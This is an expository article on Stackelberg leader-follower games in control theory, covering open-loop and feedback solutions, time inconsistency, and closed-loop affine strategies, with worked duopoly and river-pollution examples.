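# Leader-follower (Stackelberg) games in control theory and in gradient-based learning

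## What is a leader-follower game, and what does playing it over time add?

A leader-follower game is a mathematical model of two decision-makers. One, the leader, announces how it will behave, and the other, the follower, then does whatever is best for itself. The leader can work out the follower's response beforehand, so it chooses the announcement that will lead to the best result for itself. Economists and engineers usually call this a Stackelberg game, after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described the idea in 1934 for firms competing in a market. The model also fits a government and the firms it taxes, or a power utility and its customers. Control theorists, who study how to steer systems that change over time, took up the idea in the early 1970s. Machine-learning researchers later applied it to training problems in which two learners affect each other's results.

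### A market with two firms

Two firms sell the same product. Firm 1 makes a quantity q₁, firm 2 makes q₂, the market price is 12 − q₁ − q₂, and production costs nothing. Firm 2 earns q₂(12 − q₁ − q₂), so for any given q₁ it earns the most by making q₂ = (12 − q₁)/2.

If the firms choose at the same time, each firm's quantity must be its best reply to the other's. This happens only at q₁ = q₂ = 4, where the price is 4 and each firm earns 16. A pair of choices like this, where neither player gains by changing only its own choice, is a Nash equilibrium.

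If firm 1 instead announces its quantity first, it can substitute firm 2's reply into its own profit formula, which becomes q₁(12 − q₁)/2 and is largest at q₁ = 6. Firm 2 replies with 3 and the price falls to 3. The leader earns 18 and the follower 9.

The extra profit depends on firm 1 keeping its word. Once firm 2 has settled on 3, firm 1 could raise its profit to 20.25 by making 4.5 instead. But if firm 2 expected this, it would make more than 3. The model therefore assumes that the announcement is binding. The same incentive to deviate appears in games over time, where it is called time inconsistency. A strategy that was best for the leader at the start is no longer best when the leader solves the problem again later.

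Leading cannot hurt firm 1 compared with simultaneous play, since it could always announce 4 and get 4 in return. Following can still be more profitable than leading. If the firms set prices instead, and each sells 12 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, simultaneous play gives each a profit of 32. With a leader, the leader earns about 32.1 and the follower about 33.2, because the follower can undercut a price it already knows. Cruz (1975), in *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games*, observed that a potential leader who anticipates this may give away enough information for the other player to lead, though the other player need not accept the role.

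### Strategies, reactions and ties

In the duopoly the leader announces a number, but in general a leader announces a strategy, which is a rule that turns what a player has observed into an action. "Make 6" is a strategy that gives the same action whatever the player observes. "Open the sluice further as the water rises" is a strategy whose action depends on the water level.

Write γ₁ for the leader's strategy and γ₂ for the follower's, with J₁ and J₂ for their costs. (Control engineers minimise costs; a profit is a cost with the sign turned round.) The follower's reaction set contains all its best responses to what the leader has announced:

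R(γ₁) = all γ₂ for which J₂(γ₁, γ₂) ≤ J₂(γ₁, γ), whatever other strategy γ the follower might use.

When this set has a single member, the leader chooses the γ₁ that minimizes J₁, taking into account how the follower's reply depends on γ₁. This γ₁ is the Stackelberg strategy, and together with the follower's reply it forms the Stackelberg solution. The leader must know the follower's cost function, but the follower doesn't need to know the leader's because the leader announces its strategy before the follower replies.

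The reaction set may have several members, and then the definition needs a rule for ties. Say the leader can announce A or B. After A the follower has two replies that cost it exactly the same, but one of them costs the leader 1 and the other costs it 10. After B the follower has one best reply, which costs the leader 4. An indifferent follower has no reason to do the leader a favour. Basar and Cruz (1981), in *Concepts and Methods in Multi-Person Coordination and Control*, accordingly let the leader secure itself against the worst case and choose γ₁ to minimise

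the largest value of J₁(γ₁, γ₂) over all γ₂ in R(γ₁).

A leader who follows this rule values A at 10 and announces B. A leader who instead assumes that the follower will choose the tied reply that is best for the leader announces A. *Min-Max and Min-Min Stackelberg Strategies with Closed-Loop Information Structure*, by Jungers, Trelat and Abou-Kandil, studies both conventions. Ties never occur in the duopoly, but they can occur in games played over time. If the leader announces a nonlinear rule, the follower's cost may have several equally low minima.

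### How the idea reached control theory

Von Stackelberg's firms competed in a static market. Chen and Cruz (1972) extended the concept to games played over time in *Stackelburg solution for two-person games with biased information patterns*. The information is biased in that one player knows only its own cost function while the other knows both, which makes the better-informed player the natural leader. In the retrospective lecture *Half-a-Century Evolution of Dynamic Game Theory*, Başar (2026) credits a 1973 paper by Simaan and Cruz with starting research on Stackelberg differential games, which run in continuous time. Simaan and Cruz (1973) published more on the concept later that year in *Additional aspects of the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games*.

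Leader-follower games appealed to engineers of large systems because collecting information from an organisation's many decision-makers in one place, processing it and sending orders back is a heavy burden. *Stackelberg Strategies and Incentives in Multiperson Deterministic Decision Problems* (Zheng, Basar and Cruz, 1984) describes a headquarters that cannot dictate every subdivision's task in fine detail. Instead, the headquarters announces policies for allocating resources, sharing profits, or rewarding and penalising, and the subdivisions respond. Ordinary optimisation does not fit this case because the subdivisions have their own aims, and Nash equilibrium does not capture the fact that one party sets the terms.

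Basar and Cruz give another example, in which chemical plants sit along a river. The municipality can take measurements in the river, and it wants a scheme of subsidies or fines that will keep pollution below limits that tighten over the years. Announcing a single number, which worked in the duopoly, would work poorly here. The municipality would like to announce how it will respond to its measurements.

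### State, dynamics and cost

To describe a game over time one needs a state, a list of numbers x(k) that sums up where the system stands at time k: the pollution in the river, say, or the position and speed of a vehicle. The dynamics give the next state from the current one and from the two players' actions, u for the leader and v for the follower:

x(k+1) = f(k, x(k), u(k), v(k)).

Each player's cost adds up terms for the states and actions along the way and a term for the final state. Most of the exact results concern the linear-quadratic game, in which the state changes linearly and costs are quadratic:

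x(k+1) = A x(k) + B₁u(k) + B₂v(k),

Jᵢ = x(N)ᵀSᵢx(N) + the sum over k of [x(k)ᵀQᵢx(k) + u(k)ᵀRᵢ₁u(k) + v(k)ᵀRᵢ₂v(k)].

Here i is 1 for the leader and 2 for the follower, N is the final time, and A, B, S, Q and R are matrices, which may also vary with k. The matrices in the cost set the weight each player puts on keeping the state near zero, on its own effort and on the other player's effort. Control theorists like this class because it is simple to solve with a single controller. The best action is then a linear function of the state, and a backward recursion gives the coefficients. This makes the class a fair test of how adding a second player changes the theory.

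The smallest interesting case has two steps and a single number for a state:

- x₂ = x₁ − v (the follower acts)
- x₃ = x₂ − u (the leader acts)
- starting state: x₁ = 1
- leader's cost: x₃² + 2u² + b v², with b = 2
- follower's cost: x₃² + v²

In this game, x can represent waste in the river. The follower removes v of it, the leader then removes u, and both suffer from what is left. The follower pays only for its own cleaning. The leader pays for its own cleaning and, with weight b, for the follower's, as a municipality would if it subsidised the plant. *Stackelberg Equilibria for Discrete-Time Dynamic Games* (Staňková and De Schutter, 2011) uses a game with the same structure but different coefficients to show where the difficulties begin.

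In the two-step example, the follower acts first. *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability* (Ho, Luh and Muralidharan, 1981) stresses that the leader is the player who announces its strategy first, whoever acts first. The duopoly did not show this difference because the leader both announced and acted first. In the paper's classification of one-stage games, the leader may act before the follower, at the same time, or afterwards. The paper calls the last case a reversed information structure, because the leader's action can then depend on the follower's. In the two-step example, the leader does not observe v directly but can work it out exactly from x₂, since x₂ = 1 − v.

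### What each player can observe

The information structure specifies what each player knows and remembers whenever it acts, including whether the leader sees x₂. Most of the theory deals with three cases.

| Kind of strategy | What the rule may use at time k | The leader's rule in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | the time and the initial state | a number u, fixed at the start |
| Memoryless closed-loop | the time and the current state | u as a function of x₂ |
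| Closed-loop with memory | the time, the current state and past states | u as a function of x₂ and x₁ |

The follower in the example acts once, at the start, and sees x₁ in every case. Memory also seems unnecessary here, since x₁ is always 1 and the leader can build that value into a memoryless rule. Memory begins to matter when the leader wants one rule that works for every starting state.

The names vary in the literature. Hämäläinen (1978), in *Nash and Stackelberg Solutions to General Linear-Quadratic Two Player Difference Games*, calls the two closed-loop cases "zero-memory" and "perfect memory". Staňková and De Schutter reserve "closed-loop" for rules with memory and use "feedback" for rules that depend on the current state alone, while Cruz's survey uses "closed-loop" whenever the players know the current state. "Feedback" has another meaning in "feedback Stackelberg solution", where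 the leader commits for only one stage at a time. Readers should check which kind of closed-loop strategy a theorem covers, because the answers differ.

With a single controller and no noise, a fixed schedule of actions does as well as the best reactive rule, because someone who knows the dynamics and the starting state can calculate every later state in advance. Chen and Cruz pointed out that in Stackelberg games, open-loop strategies (fixed schedules) and feedback strategies (reactive rules) can lead to different solutions.

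Time adds least in open-loop play. Hämäläinen shows this for the linear-quadratic game by stacking all the states into one long vector and each player's actions into a vector of their own. The dynamics become a single linear equation, the costs become quadratic functions of the initial state and the stacked actions, and the game becomes static. The leader solves it as firm 1 solved the duopoly, but with vectors in place of quantities. It finds the follower's reply, substitutes that into its own cost and minimises the result.

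Once the leader can react to the state, that recipe is harder to apply, because the follower's reply depends on the leader's whole rule and not just on the action it produces. Three possible rules in the two-step example show this, though none is meant to be optimal. If the leader commits to u = 1/3 regardless of the state, the final state is 2/3 − v. The follower minimises (2/3 − v)² + v² by choosing v = 1/3, which leaves x₂ = 2/3. If the leader instead announces u = x₂/2, the action is still 1/3 when x₂ is 2/3, but the final state is now (1 − v)/2. The follower cuts its effort to v = 1/5 because the leader will clear half of the remaining waste. A third rule, u = 2/3 − x₂/2, also gives 1/3 at x₂ = 2/3, but the leader does less the more waste it finds. The follower's best reply rises to v = 5/13, or about 0.38. All three rules prescribe the same action at x₂ = 2/3, but their differences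 at other states are enough to nearly double the follower's effort between the second rule and the third.

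## What does the leader lose by fixing its actions in advance, or by deciding stage by stage?

A reactive rule is hard to optimise because the follower responds to the whole rule. Control theorists in the early 1970s avoided this difficulty in two ways. The leader can announce an open-loop schedule, or it can make no commitment about later stages and choose each action when its stage arrives, as in the feedback Stackelberg solution. The leader loses something either way, and the two-step river example shows how much.

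### A schedule for the river

In the example the follower removes v of the waste, the leader then removes u, and x₃ = 1 − v − u is left. Suppose the leader fixes the number u at the start. The follower minimises (1 − v − u)² + v², so it removes v = (1 − u)/2, and the same amount is left at the end. The leader's cost, x₃² + 2u² + 2v², becomes

¾(1 − u)² + 2u².

This is smallest at u = 3/11. The follower then removes 4/11, and the leader's cost is 6/11, or about 0.545.

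Suppose the follower has acted, so that x₂ = 7/11, and the leader reconsiders its choice. The leader can no longer influence the follower's effort, and its remaining cost is (7/11 − u)² + 2u², which is smallest at u = 7/33. The leader had announced 3/11, or 9/33, so it would now prefer to clean less than it promised.

The leader promised the extra cleaning to get the follower to do less, because the leader's penalty includes twice the square of the follower's effort, v. With a fixed schedule, the leader can lower v only by announcing a high u. Once the follower has acted, the extra cleaning can no longer lower v and only adds to the leader's penalty.

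### The general open-loop solution

The same reasoning works for games of any length. The derivation is neatest in continuous time, where the state changes at the rate

ẋ = Ax + B₁u + B₂v

(the dot means a rate of change) from a known x(0) until a final time T. Each player pays for the state and for its own effort:

J₁ = ½ x(T)ᵀS₁x(T) + ½ ∫ (xᵀQ₁x + uᵀR₁u) dt,

J₂ = ½ x(T)ᵀS₂x(T) + ½ ∫ (xᵀQ₂x + vᵀR₂v) dt.

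Bensoussan, Chen and Sethi (2012), in *The Maximum Principle for Global Solutions of Stochastic Stackelberg Differential Games*, solve a version with random disturbances. Without the disturbances, the steps are as follows.

The follower knows the leader's schedule u(t), so it faces an ordinary control problem. The standard tool is Pontryagin's minimum principle. It introduces a costate p₂(t), which measures how much a small change of the state at time t would alter the follower's remaining cost. At each moment the follower chooses the v that minimises its running cost plus p₂ᵀẋ. This gives

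v = −R₂⁻¹B₂ᵀp₂, with −ṗ₂ = Aᵀp₂ + Q₂x and p₂(T) = S₂x(T).

The state runs forwards from a known initial value, and the costate runs backwards from the final time, where its relation to the state is known.

The leader can substitute this reply into its own problem. It then minimises J₁ subject to two differential equations, one for x and one for p₂, so the follower's costate has become an extra state in the leader's problem. Applying the minimum principle again requires a multiplier for each of them: p₁ for x, and y for p₂. The result is

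u = −R₁⁻¹B₁ᵀp₁,

−ṗ₁ = Aᵀp₁ + Q₁x − Q₂y, with p₁(T) = S₁x(T) − S₂y(T),

ẏ = Ay + B₂R₂⁻¹B₂ᵀp₁, with y(0) = 0.

The multiplier y(t) measures how the leader's cost would change if the follower's costate p₂(t) shifted slightly. At time 0, the past places no constraint on p₂(0). It depends only on the future, including the actions the leader is announcing at that moment. At the leader's optimum, no small shift in p₂(0) can lower the leader's cost, so y(0) = 0.

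There are now four linear differential equations, with x and y known at the start and p₁ and p₂ tied to them at the end. The usual way to solve such a system is to look for a matrix K(t) that turns the pair (x, y) into the pair (p₁, p₂). Substituting this relation into the four equations gives a Riccati-type equation, which one solves backwards from T:

−K̇ = KÂ + ÂᵀK − KB̂K + Q̂, with K(T) = Ŝ.

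Here  has two copies of A on its diagonal, and the other matrices have the blocks

| Matrix | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| B̂ | B₁R₁⁻¹B₁ᵀ, B₂R₂⁻¹B₂ᵀ | −B₂R₂⁻¹B₂ᵀ, 0 |
| Q̂ | Q₁, −Q₂ | Q₂, 0 |
| Ŝ | S₁, −S₂ | S₂, 0 |

The equation for K has the same form as a single controller's Riccati equation but lacks its symmetric matrices, so it is hard to tell whether K exists all the way back to time 0. Bensoussan and colleagues prove that the leader has exactly one optimal schedule when the weights on the state are non-negative and those on effort are positive. Their proof that K exists covers only the case where the state is a single number and the two players' coefficients stay in fixed proportions.

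The derivation requires u to be a function of time alone. If the leader's rule used the state, the derivative of that rule would enter the follower's costate equation. *Nonclassical Control Problems and Stackelberg Games* (Papavassilopoulos and Cruz, 1978) points out that this takes the problem outside classical control.

### Why the leader would change its schedule

A continuous version of the river example shows the effect of y. The two players remove waste at rates u and v from time 0 to time 1, so ẋ = −u − v, with x(0) = 1. Each player's cost is half of x(1)² plus half the integral of its own squared removal rate. Both costates are constant, and the formulas reduce to u = p₁, v = p₂ = x(1) and y(t) = p₁t. The end condition p₁ = x(1) − y(1) gives p₁ = x(1)/2. The leader therefore removes waste at the rate 1/5 and the follower at 2/5, leaving 2/5 of the waste at time 1.

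If both had fixed their schedules simultaneously, each would have removed waste at a rate of 1/3. The leader holds back because it knows that the follower will make up part of the difference. y rises steadily from zero, reaching 1/10 at half-time. Every new problem starts with y = 0, so a leader who solved the problem afresh at half-time would reset y to zero and announce a rate of 14/55 (about 0.25) instead of the promised 0.2. By then, holding back has already drawn out the follower's extra effort in the first half. It can now affect only the second half, so it is worth less to the leader.

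This is time inconsistency, and it occurs in almost all such games. *Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (Lü, Ma and Wang, 2026) proves it for every noise-free game with a one-dimensional state that starts away from zero, constant coefficients, positive weights, and two players who can both affect the state. Suppose the leader solved the problem again at every moment and always got the same plan. Each new problem starts with y = 0, so y would have to be zero throughout. The equation for y then forces p₁ to be zero, which means that the leader never acts. The equation for p₁ then forces x to be zero, which contradicts the starting state. The paper reaches the same conclusion for a leader who announces a memoryless closed-loop rule.

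Simaan and Cruz found the effect in 1973, in a two-stage game with only a few possible states. Cruz observed that the follower, unlike the leader, has no reason to change its strategy midway as long as the leader keeps to its announced strategy. If the leader recomputes its plan at regular intervals, however, only the first part of each plan takes effect, and the leader's strategy may fluctuate.

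Economists found the same problem in government policy when Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a government's best policy can be time-inconsistent if the public anticipates it. Dockner and Neck explain why the two findings match in *Dynamic Games and Rational-Expectations Models of Macroeconomic Policies*. In a model with rational expectations, some variables, such as asset prices, depend on the policies people expect, just as the follower's costate depends on the leader's future actions. The government's problem is identical to an open-loop leader's under certain conditions, one of which is that the model has as many forward-looking variables as ordinary state variables. Its time inconsistency then follows from the condition y(0) = 0.

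An open-loop plan is still useful if the leader can bind itself to it, for example by a contract or a law. Kydland (1976), in *Decentralized Stabilization Policies*, thought it wrong to assume such commitment in economic policy, because the players will foresee that the leader is going to abandon its plan. Kydland therefore favoured a solution in which the leader never has a reason to change course.

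### Deciding one stage at a time

Simaan and Cruz introduced the feedback Stackelberg solution in 1973, in which both players expect the leader to decide afresh at every stage. Cruz later proposed calling it a "Stackelberg equilibrium strategy" because it still holds if the leader reconsiders at a later stage.

One computes it backwards from the final time. Let V₁(k, x) and V₂(k, x) be the costs that the two players still face at stage k when the state is x. At the final time, these are the costs of the final state. At any earlier stage, once the later stages are solved, the calculation has three steps.

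1. For each possible action u of the leader, find the v that minimises the follower's cost at this stage plus V₂(k+1, ·) at the state that results. Call this reply r(x, u).
2. Find the u that minimises the leader's cost at this stage plus V₁(k+1, ·), taking into account that the follower will play r(x, u).
3. Record the resulting costs as V₁(k, x) and V₂(k, x), and go back one stage.

The follower reacts only to the leader's current action, because the leader has not committed to any later ones. *Feedback Stackelberg-Nash equilibria in difference games with quasi-hierarchical interactions and inequality constraints* (Mohapatra, Reddy and Zaccour, 2025) studies games in which each player makes some decisions in sequence and others simultaneously, and in which constraints link the players' choices.

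In the two-step river the leader acts last. Given x₂, it minimises (x₂ − u)² + 2u² and removes u = x₂/3, which leaves two thirds of x₂. The follower knows this in advance, so it minimises (4/9)(1 − v)² + v² and removes v = 4/13. That leaves x₂ = 9/13, and the leader then removes u = 3/13.

| | Fixed schedule | Stage by stage |
|---|---|---|
| Follower removes v | 4/11 ≈ 0.364 | 4/13 ≈ 0.308 |
| Leader removes u | 3/11 ≈ 0.273 | 3/13 ≈ 0.231 |
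| Waste left, x₃ | 4/11 ≈ 0.364 | 6/13 ≈ 0.462 |
| Leader's cost | 6/11 ≈ 0.545 | 86/169 ≈ 0.509 |
| Follower's cost | 32/121 ≈ 0.264 | 52/169 ≈ 0.308 |

The leader loses its power to commit when it decides stage by stage, but it does better because its action now depends on the state. As with the rule u = x₂/2, the follower works less when it knows that the leader will clear part of whatever remains. This helps the leader, which counts the follower's effort double. A leader with a fixed schedule also wants the follower to work less, but it has to do extra cleaning to achieve this.

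The whole gain over the schedule comes from reacting to the state. The result does not mean that commitment itself is harmful, since a leader who could commit to a rule could announce u = x₂/3 and secure 0.509, or reach 1/2 with a better rule. Leadership within a stage plays no part either, because only one player acts at each stage. A feedback Nash solution, in which neither player leads, gives the same numbers.

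### When stage-by-stage play is worse

Whether the reaction outweighs the lost commitment depends on the costs. In the same example, but with a general weight b on the follower's effort in the leader's cost, the leader's cost is 2(1 + b)/(9 + b) under the fixed schedule and (54 + 16b)/169 under stage-by-stage play. Stage-by-stage play has the lower cost for b between about 1.2 and 7.5, which includes the b = 2 used so far.

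At b = 0 the follower's effort adds nothing to the leader's cost, so the leader would prefer the follower to do most of the cleaning. But when it decides stage by stage, the leader will clear a third of whatever waste is left, and this raises its cost to 0.320, compared with 0.222 under a schedule fixed in advance. At b = 10 the follower's effort adds heavily to the leader's cost. Under a schedule the leader can commit to removing 11/19 of the waste, far more than it would remove once the follower had acted, and this lowers its cost to 1.16, compared with 1.27 when it decides stage by stage.

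The feedback and open-loop solutions can also coincide. *Closed-loop equilibria for Stackelberg games* (2024) works through an example in which they have the same strategies and the same value.

Simaan and Cruz gave a more awkward example, in which a leader that decides stage by stage does no better than in a feedback Nash solution. Firm 1 in the duopoly could not lose by leading, because it could always announce its Nash quantity. Over several stages, announcing the Nash action may not protect the leader, because leadership also changes the solutions of the later stages. Başar, Haurie and Ricci (1985), in *On the Dominance of Capitalists Leadership in a 'Feedback-Stackelberg' Solution*, suspected that this example had discouraged economists from using the feedback Stackelberg solution, and offered a case in its favour.

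In one model, workers choose what share of output to consume and capitalists choose how much of the rest to invest. Bargaining for a larger share reduces output, for instance through strikes. If the workers lead, the outcome is the same as in the feedback Nash equilibrium, because the capitalists' best investment does not depend on what the workers demand. If the capitalists announce their investment at the start of each period, the workers moderate their demands, and neither group does worse than in the feedback Nash equilibrium. Both can do better.

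Başar and colleagues also objected to open-loop plans on practical grounds. Most economic models simplify uncertain events, and a fixed schedule cannot adapt when something unexpected happens. The backward recursion also works for games with random disturbances, provided that the probabilities of those disturbances depend only on the present.

In Kydland's small model of the US economy, the fiscal authorities set the government deficit each period, and the Federal Reserve then sets the interest rate. Leading stage by stage lowers the fiscal authorities' total loss by about 3.5 percent compared with feedback Nash play, and the Federal Reserve's loss also falls slightly. Kydland did not compare these losses with those under a binding schedule.

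### The same solution in continuous time

If the stages become shorter and shorter, the leader's commitment shrinks to an instant. Başar and Haurie (1982), in *Feedback Equilibria in Differential Games with Structural and Modal Uncertainties*, used this idea to extend the feedback Stackelberg solution to continuous time. Write g₁ and g₂ for the players' running costs, f for the rate of change of the state, and ∇V for the gradient of V with respect to the state. At each time and state, the follower's reply r(t, x, u) is the v that minimises

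g₂(x, u, v) + ∇V₂ · f(x, u, v).

The leader's cost satisfies

−∂V₁/∂t = the minimum over u of [g₁(x, u, r) + ∇V₁ · f(x, u, r)],

and the follower's cost satisfies

−∂V₂/∂t = g₂(x, u, r) + ∇V₂ · f(x, u, r), evaluated at the leader's chosen u.

These are two coupled Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations, where a single controller would have one. Neither can be solved alone, because V₁ depends on the follower's reply and V₂ depends on the leader's choice. *A Verification Theorem for Stackelberg Stochastic Differential Games in Feedback Information Pattern* (2021) gives conditions under which a solution of the equations yields an equilibrium in games with noise.

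In the linear-quadratic game described above, each V is a quadratic function ½xᵀPᵢx. The players use u = −R₁⁻¹B₁ᵀP₁x and v = −R₂⁻¹B₂ᵀP₂x, and the matrices satisfy

−Ṗᵢ = FᵀPᵢ + PᵢF + Qᵢ + PᵢBᵢRᵢ⁻¹BᵢᵀPᵢ, with Pᵢ(T) = Sᵢ,

where F = A − B₁R₁⁻¹B₁ᵀP₁ − B₂R₂⁻¹B₂ᵀP₂.

The follower's reply does not depend on the leader's action u, so the leader gains nothing by moving a moment earlier, and the equations are those of a feedback Nash game. In the noisy games that Lü and colleagues study, the reply depends on u only if both players' actions affect the size of the noise.

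Both players in the continuous river game have the same costs, so when they decide moment by moment they end up equal, with a cost of 1/8 each. With a binding schedule, the leader's cost was 1/10 and the follower's was 4/25, so deciding moment by moment raises the leader's cost by a quarter. Both players make slightly less effort because each expects the other to remove part of whatever it leaves behind.

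For decades, nobody had proved that the games with ever shorter stages converge to these equations, and in the linear-quadratic case researchers could prove existence of a solution only for short horizons and for noise that the players' actions do not affect. Lü and colleagues avoid taking the limit. Their leader uses a linear rule u = Θ(t)x, and their follower solves its full control problem against that rule for all the remaining time. The rule is a closed-loop equilibrium if the leader cannot lower its cost, to first order, by changing Θ during a very short interval, given that the follower adjusts to the change. This condition leads to the same Riccati equations as the coupled Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman system.

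They also prove that the equations have a unique solution over any finite horizon in three cases. In the first two, the state and both actions are single numbers, and the follower's action either does not affect the noise or always affects it by at least some minimum amount. The third case allows a state of any dimension, but the follower must not affect the noise, its coefficients must vary smoothly, and B₂ must have full rank, so that the follower can push the state in every direction at once.

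Full rank is a strong requirement. A vehicle's state includes its position and speed, but the engine acts directly only on the speed, so the theorem does not cover a follower who drives a vehicle. Lü and colleagues also consider only linear rules for the leader, and it is still open whether nonlinear equilibria also exist.

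## Why did standard optimal control fail once the leader could react to the state?

In the two-step river example, the leader's cost is 0.545 under a fixed schedule and 0.509 when it decides stage by stage. A better rule lowers the cost to 0.5. That rule is easy to find because the follower acts only once.

Suppose the leader announces a smooth rule u(x₂) with slope w, which is the extra cleaning the leader does for each extra unit of waste. The follower minimises x₃² + v², where x₂ = 1 − v and x₃ = x₂ − u(x₂). If the follower removes a little more waste, x₂ falls by that amount, but x₃ falls by only 1 − w times as much. Its optimal effort v therefore satisfies v = (1 − w)x₃.

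If the leader could choose both actions, it would set u = v = 1/4, which leaves 1/2 of the waste and costs it 1/2. By the follower's formula, the follower removes 1/4 unprompted if w = 1/2. So the leader needs a rule whose value is 1/4 and whose slope is 1/2 at x₂ = 3/4, such as

u = 1/4 + ½(x₂ − 3/4).

The value of the rule determines the leader's own action, and its slope determines the follower's action. In longer games the slope matters at every moment, but standard optimal control theory did not account for it. In 1978, Papavassilopoulos and Cruz found a way to include it.

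### The slope in the follower's costate equation

Take the continuous-time linear-quadratic game again, with ẋ = Ax + B₁u + B₂v, and let the leader announce a memoryless rule u(t, x). The follower still plays v = −R₂⁻¹B₂ᵀp₂, but a change of the state now also changes what the leader does, so the equation for the follower's costate p₂ gains a term:

−ṗ₂ = Aᵀp₂ + Q₂x + uₓᵀB₁ᵀp₂, with p₂(T) = S₂x(T).

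Here uₓ is the derivative of the leader's rule with respect to the state. It is a matrix if the state or the action has several components.

A single controller using a rule u(t, x) can ignore this derivative. Its costate equation would contain the term uₓᵀ(R₁u + B₁ᵀp), but the optimal u makes the bracket zero. That is why, without noise, a single controller does equally well with a schedule or a rule. In the game, the leader chooses u to suit its own cost, not the follower's, so the extra term generally remains in the follower's costate equation.

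The leader treats the follower's costate equation as part of the dynamics it has to steer. When the leader's control depends on the state, these dynamics contain both the control and its derivative with respect to the state. This makes the leader's problem a nonclassical control problem, which Pontryagin's principle in its usual form does not cover. Earlier work on leader-follower games had stopped at this difficulty and considered only controls set in advance as functions of time.

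### Choosing the value and the slope separately

Papavassilopoulos and Cruz replaced the derivative uₓ with a new control w(t), which the leader may choose independently of u(t). The leader then minimises J₁ over the two functions of time u and w, subject to

ẋ = Ax + B₁u − B₂R₂⁻¹B₂ᵀp₂,

−ṗ₂ = (A + B₁w)ᵀp₂ + Q₂x,

with x(0) given and p₂(T) = S₂x(T). This is a classical problem, since no derivative of a control appears in it.

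The two problems have the same lowest cost. Any rule u(t, x) has some value and some slope at each point of the path it produces, and the leader in the classical problem is free to pick exactly those two functions. The classical problem therefore allows a cost at least as low. Conversely, suppose u\*(t) and w\*(t) solve the classical problem and produce the path x\*(t). The leader can then announce

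u(t, x) = u\*(t) + w\*(t)(x − x\*(t)).

On the path x\*, this rule has the value u\* and the slope w\*, so it leads to the same path and cost.

A rule of this form is affine, meaning linear in the state plus a term that depends only on time. The argument doesn't assume linear dynamics or quadratic costs, so in general the leader loses nothing by using only affine rules. This remains true if the values and slopes along the path must stay within given limits. Bensoussan and colleagues extended the result to games with random disturbances, where u\* and w\* may depend on past disturbances.

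Applying the result requires a further check, because the costate equation gives only necessary conditions for the follower's best reply, and some strategies may satisfy them without being best replies. If one of these strategies gave the leader a low cost, the calculation would produce a cost that the leader could not obtain. Papavassilopoulos and Cruz showed that it is enough to rule this out when the leader's rule is affine. In the linear-quadratic game, an affine rule leaves the follower with an ordinary linear-quadratic problem, so the conditions are sufficient when the follower's weights on the state are non-negative and its weight on its own effort is positive.

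Jungers and colleagues later confirmed the final linear-quadratic result but judged some of the original arguments erroneous or incomplete. They rederived the conditions for both ways of breaking ties between the follower's equally good replies. The false candidates must be no better for the leader than the true replies if the leader expects an indifferent follower to choose in its favour, and no worse if the leader guards against the worst choice. In the linear-quadratic game the follower's reply is unique, so the two conventions give the same answer.

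### Many optimal rules, but none for every starting state

Only the value and slope along the path matter, so a leader can bend its rule elsewhere. In the two-step river, the rule

u = 1/4 + ½(x₂ − 3/4) − (x₂ − 3/4)²

also makes the follower remove 1/4 and also costs the leader 1/2. The curved rule and the affine one do differ if something unforeseen happens. If an accident raises x₂ from 3/4 to 1, the affine rule prescribes a removal of 0.375 and the curved one 0.3125. Papavassilopoulos and Cruz noted that the equivalence covers paths, costs and actions but not sensitivity, so a leader could use this freedom to make its rule more robust.

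The optimal rule generally depends on where the game starts. If the river starts with waste s instead of 1, the amounts scale with s but the optimal slope stays at 1/2, so the leader wants to remove s/4 when x₂ is 3s/4, with a slope of 1/2. A single memoryless rule that removed the right amount for every s would have to be u = x₂/3, which has a slope of 1/3. No memoryless rule can therefore have both the right values and the right slopes at all these states. A leader who remembers the starting state can achieve both by announcing u = x₂/2 − x₁/8.

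Medanic (1978), in *Closed-loop Stackelberg strategies in linear-quadratic problems*, dealt with the dependence on the starting state differently. He restricted the leader to rules that are linear in the state, and judged each rule by its average cost when the starting state is equally likely to be anywhere on the unit sphere. As Basar and Olsder (1980) explained, fixing the form of the leader's rule lets one work out the follower's reaction explicitly. The leader then only has to optimise the coefficients.

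In the two-step river, the best linear rule is about u = 0.37x₂. The leader's cost is then 0.505s², compared with s²/2 under a rule tailored to s and 0.509s² under stage-by-stage play. The coefficient is the same for every s because the state is a single number. With several state variables, the best coefficients depend on the direction in which the system starts, so Medanic's answer depends on the assumed distribution of starting states.

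### Why dynamic programming fails

Dynamic programming works backwards in time, computing the best remaining cost for each time and state. The follower can use this method once the leader has announced its rule, but Bensoussan and colleagues pointed out that the leader cannot, because the follower's best remaining cost depends on the leader's whole future rule as well as the current state.

In the classical version of the leader's problem, the state is the pair (x, p₂), where p₂ is the follower's costate. A leader who solved the problem again halfway through would keep x but could choose a new p₂, so the original plan is time-inconsistent, as it is with a fixed schedule. Papavassilopoulos and Cruz showed that dynamic programming works only when y, the leader's multiplier for p₂, is zero throughout. In that case the follower's costate equation does not constrain the leader, and the leader's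 problem is the same as if it chose both players' actions.

### A slope with no cost

Another difficulty arises because the leader can choose the value and slope of its rule independently. The leader's cost depends on its actions but does not penalize a steep rule. Control theorists call this problem singular because the slope enters the leader's optimality conditions only linearly, so setting a derivative to zero does not determine the slope.

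For the game above, with a single state and single actions, the part of the leader's Hamiltonian that contains the slope is

−B₁ y p₂ w.

The Hamiltonian is the expression the leader minimises at each moment. If y and p₂ are not zero, the leader can push this term towards minus infinity by making w very large in one direction. An optimum with an unrestricted slope therefore requires B₁yp₂ = 0.

The continuous river, with the same costs for both players as before, shows what an unrestricted slope can do. Suppose the leader announces a rule with slope −K, which means that it cleans less if it finds more waste than planned. The follower's costate equation becomes ṗ₂ = −Kp₂, and its removal rate is

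v(t) = x(1)e^{K(1−t)}.

The follower works hardest at the start, since any waste it leaves then will reduce the leader's effort for longest. The leader's best removal rate along the path is constant, and its total cost is

1 / (2 + 2(1 + m)²), where m = (e^K − 1)/K, and m = 1 when K = 0.

| Slope of the leader's rule | Leader's removal rate | Waste left at time 1 | Leader's cost | Follower's cost |
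|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a schedule) | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.160 |
| −1 | 0.119 | 0.324 | 0.060 | 0.220 |
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.226 | 0.027 | 0.366 |
| −5 | 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.0005 | 1.183 |

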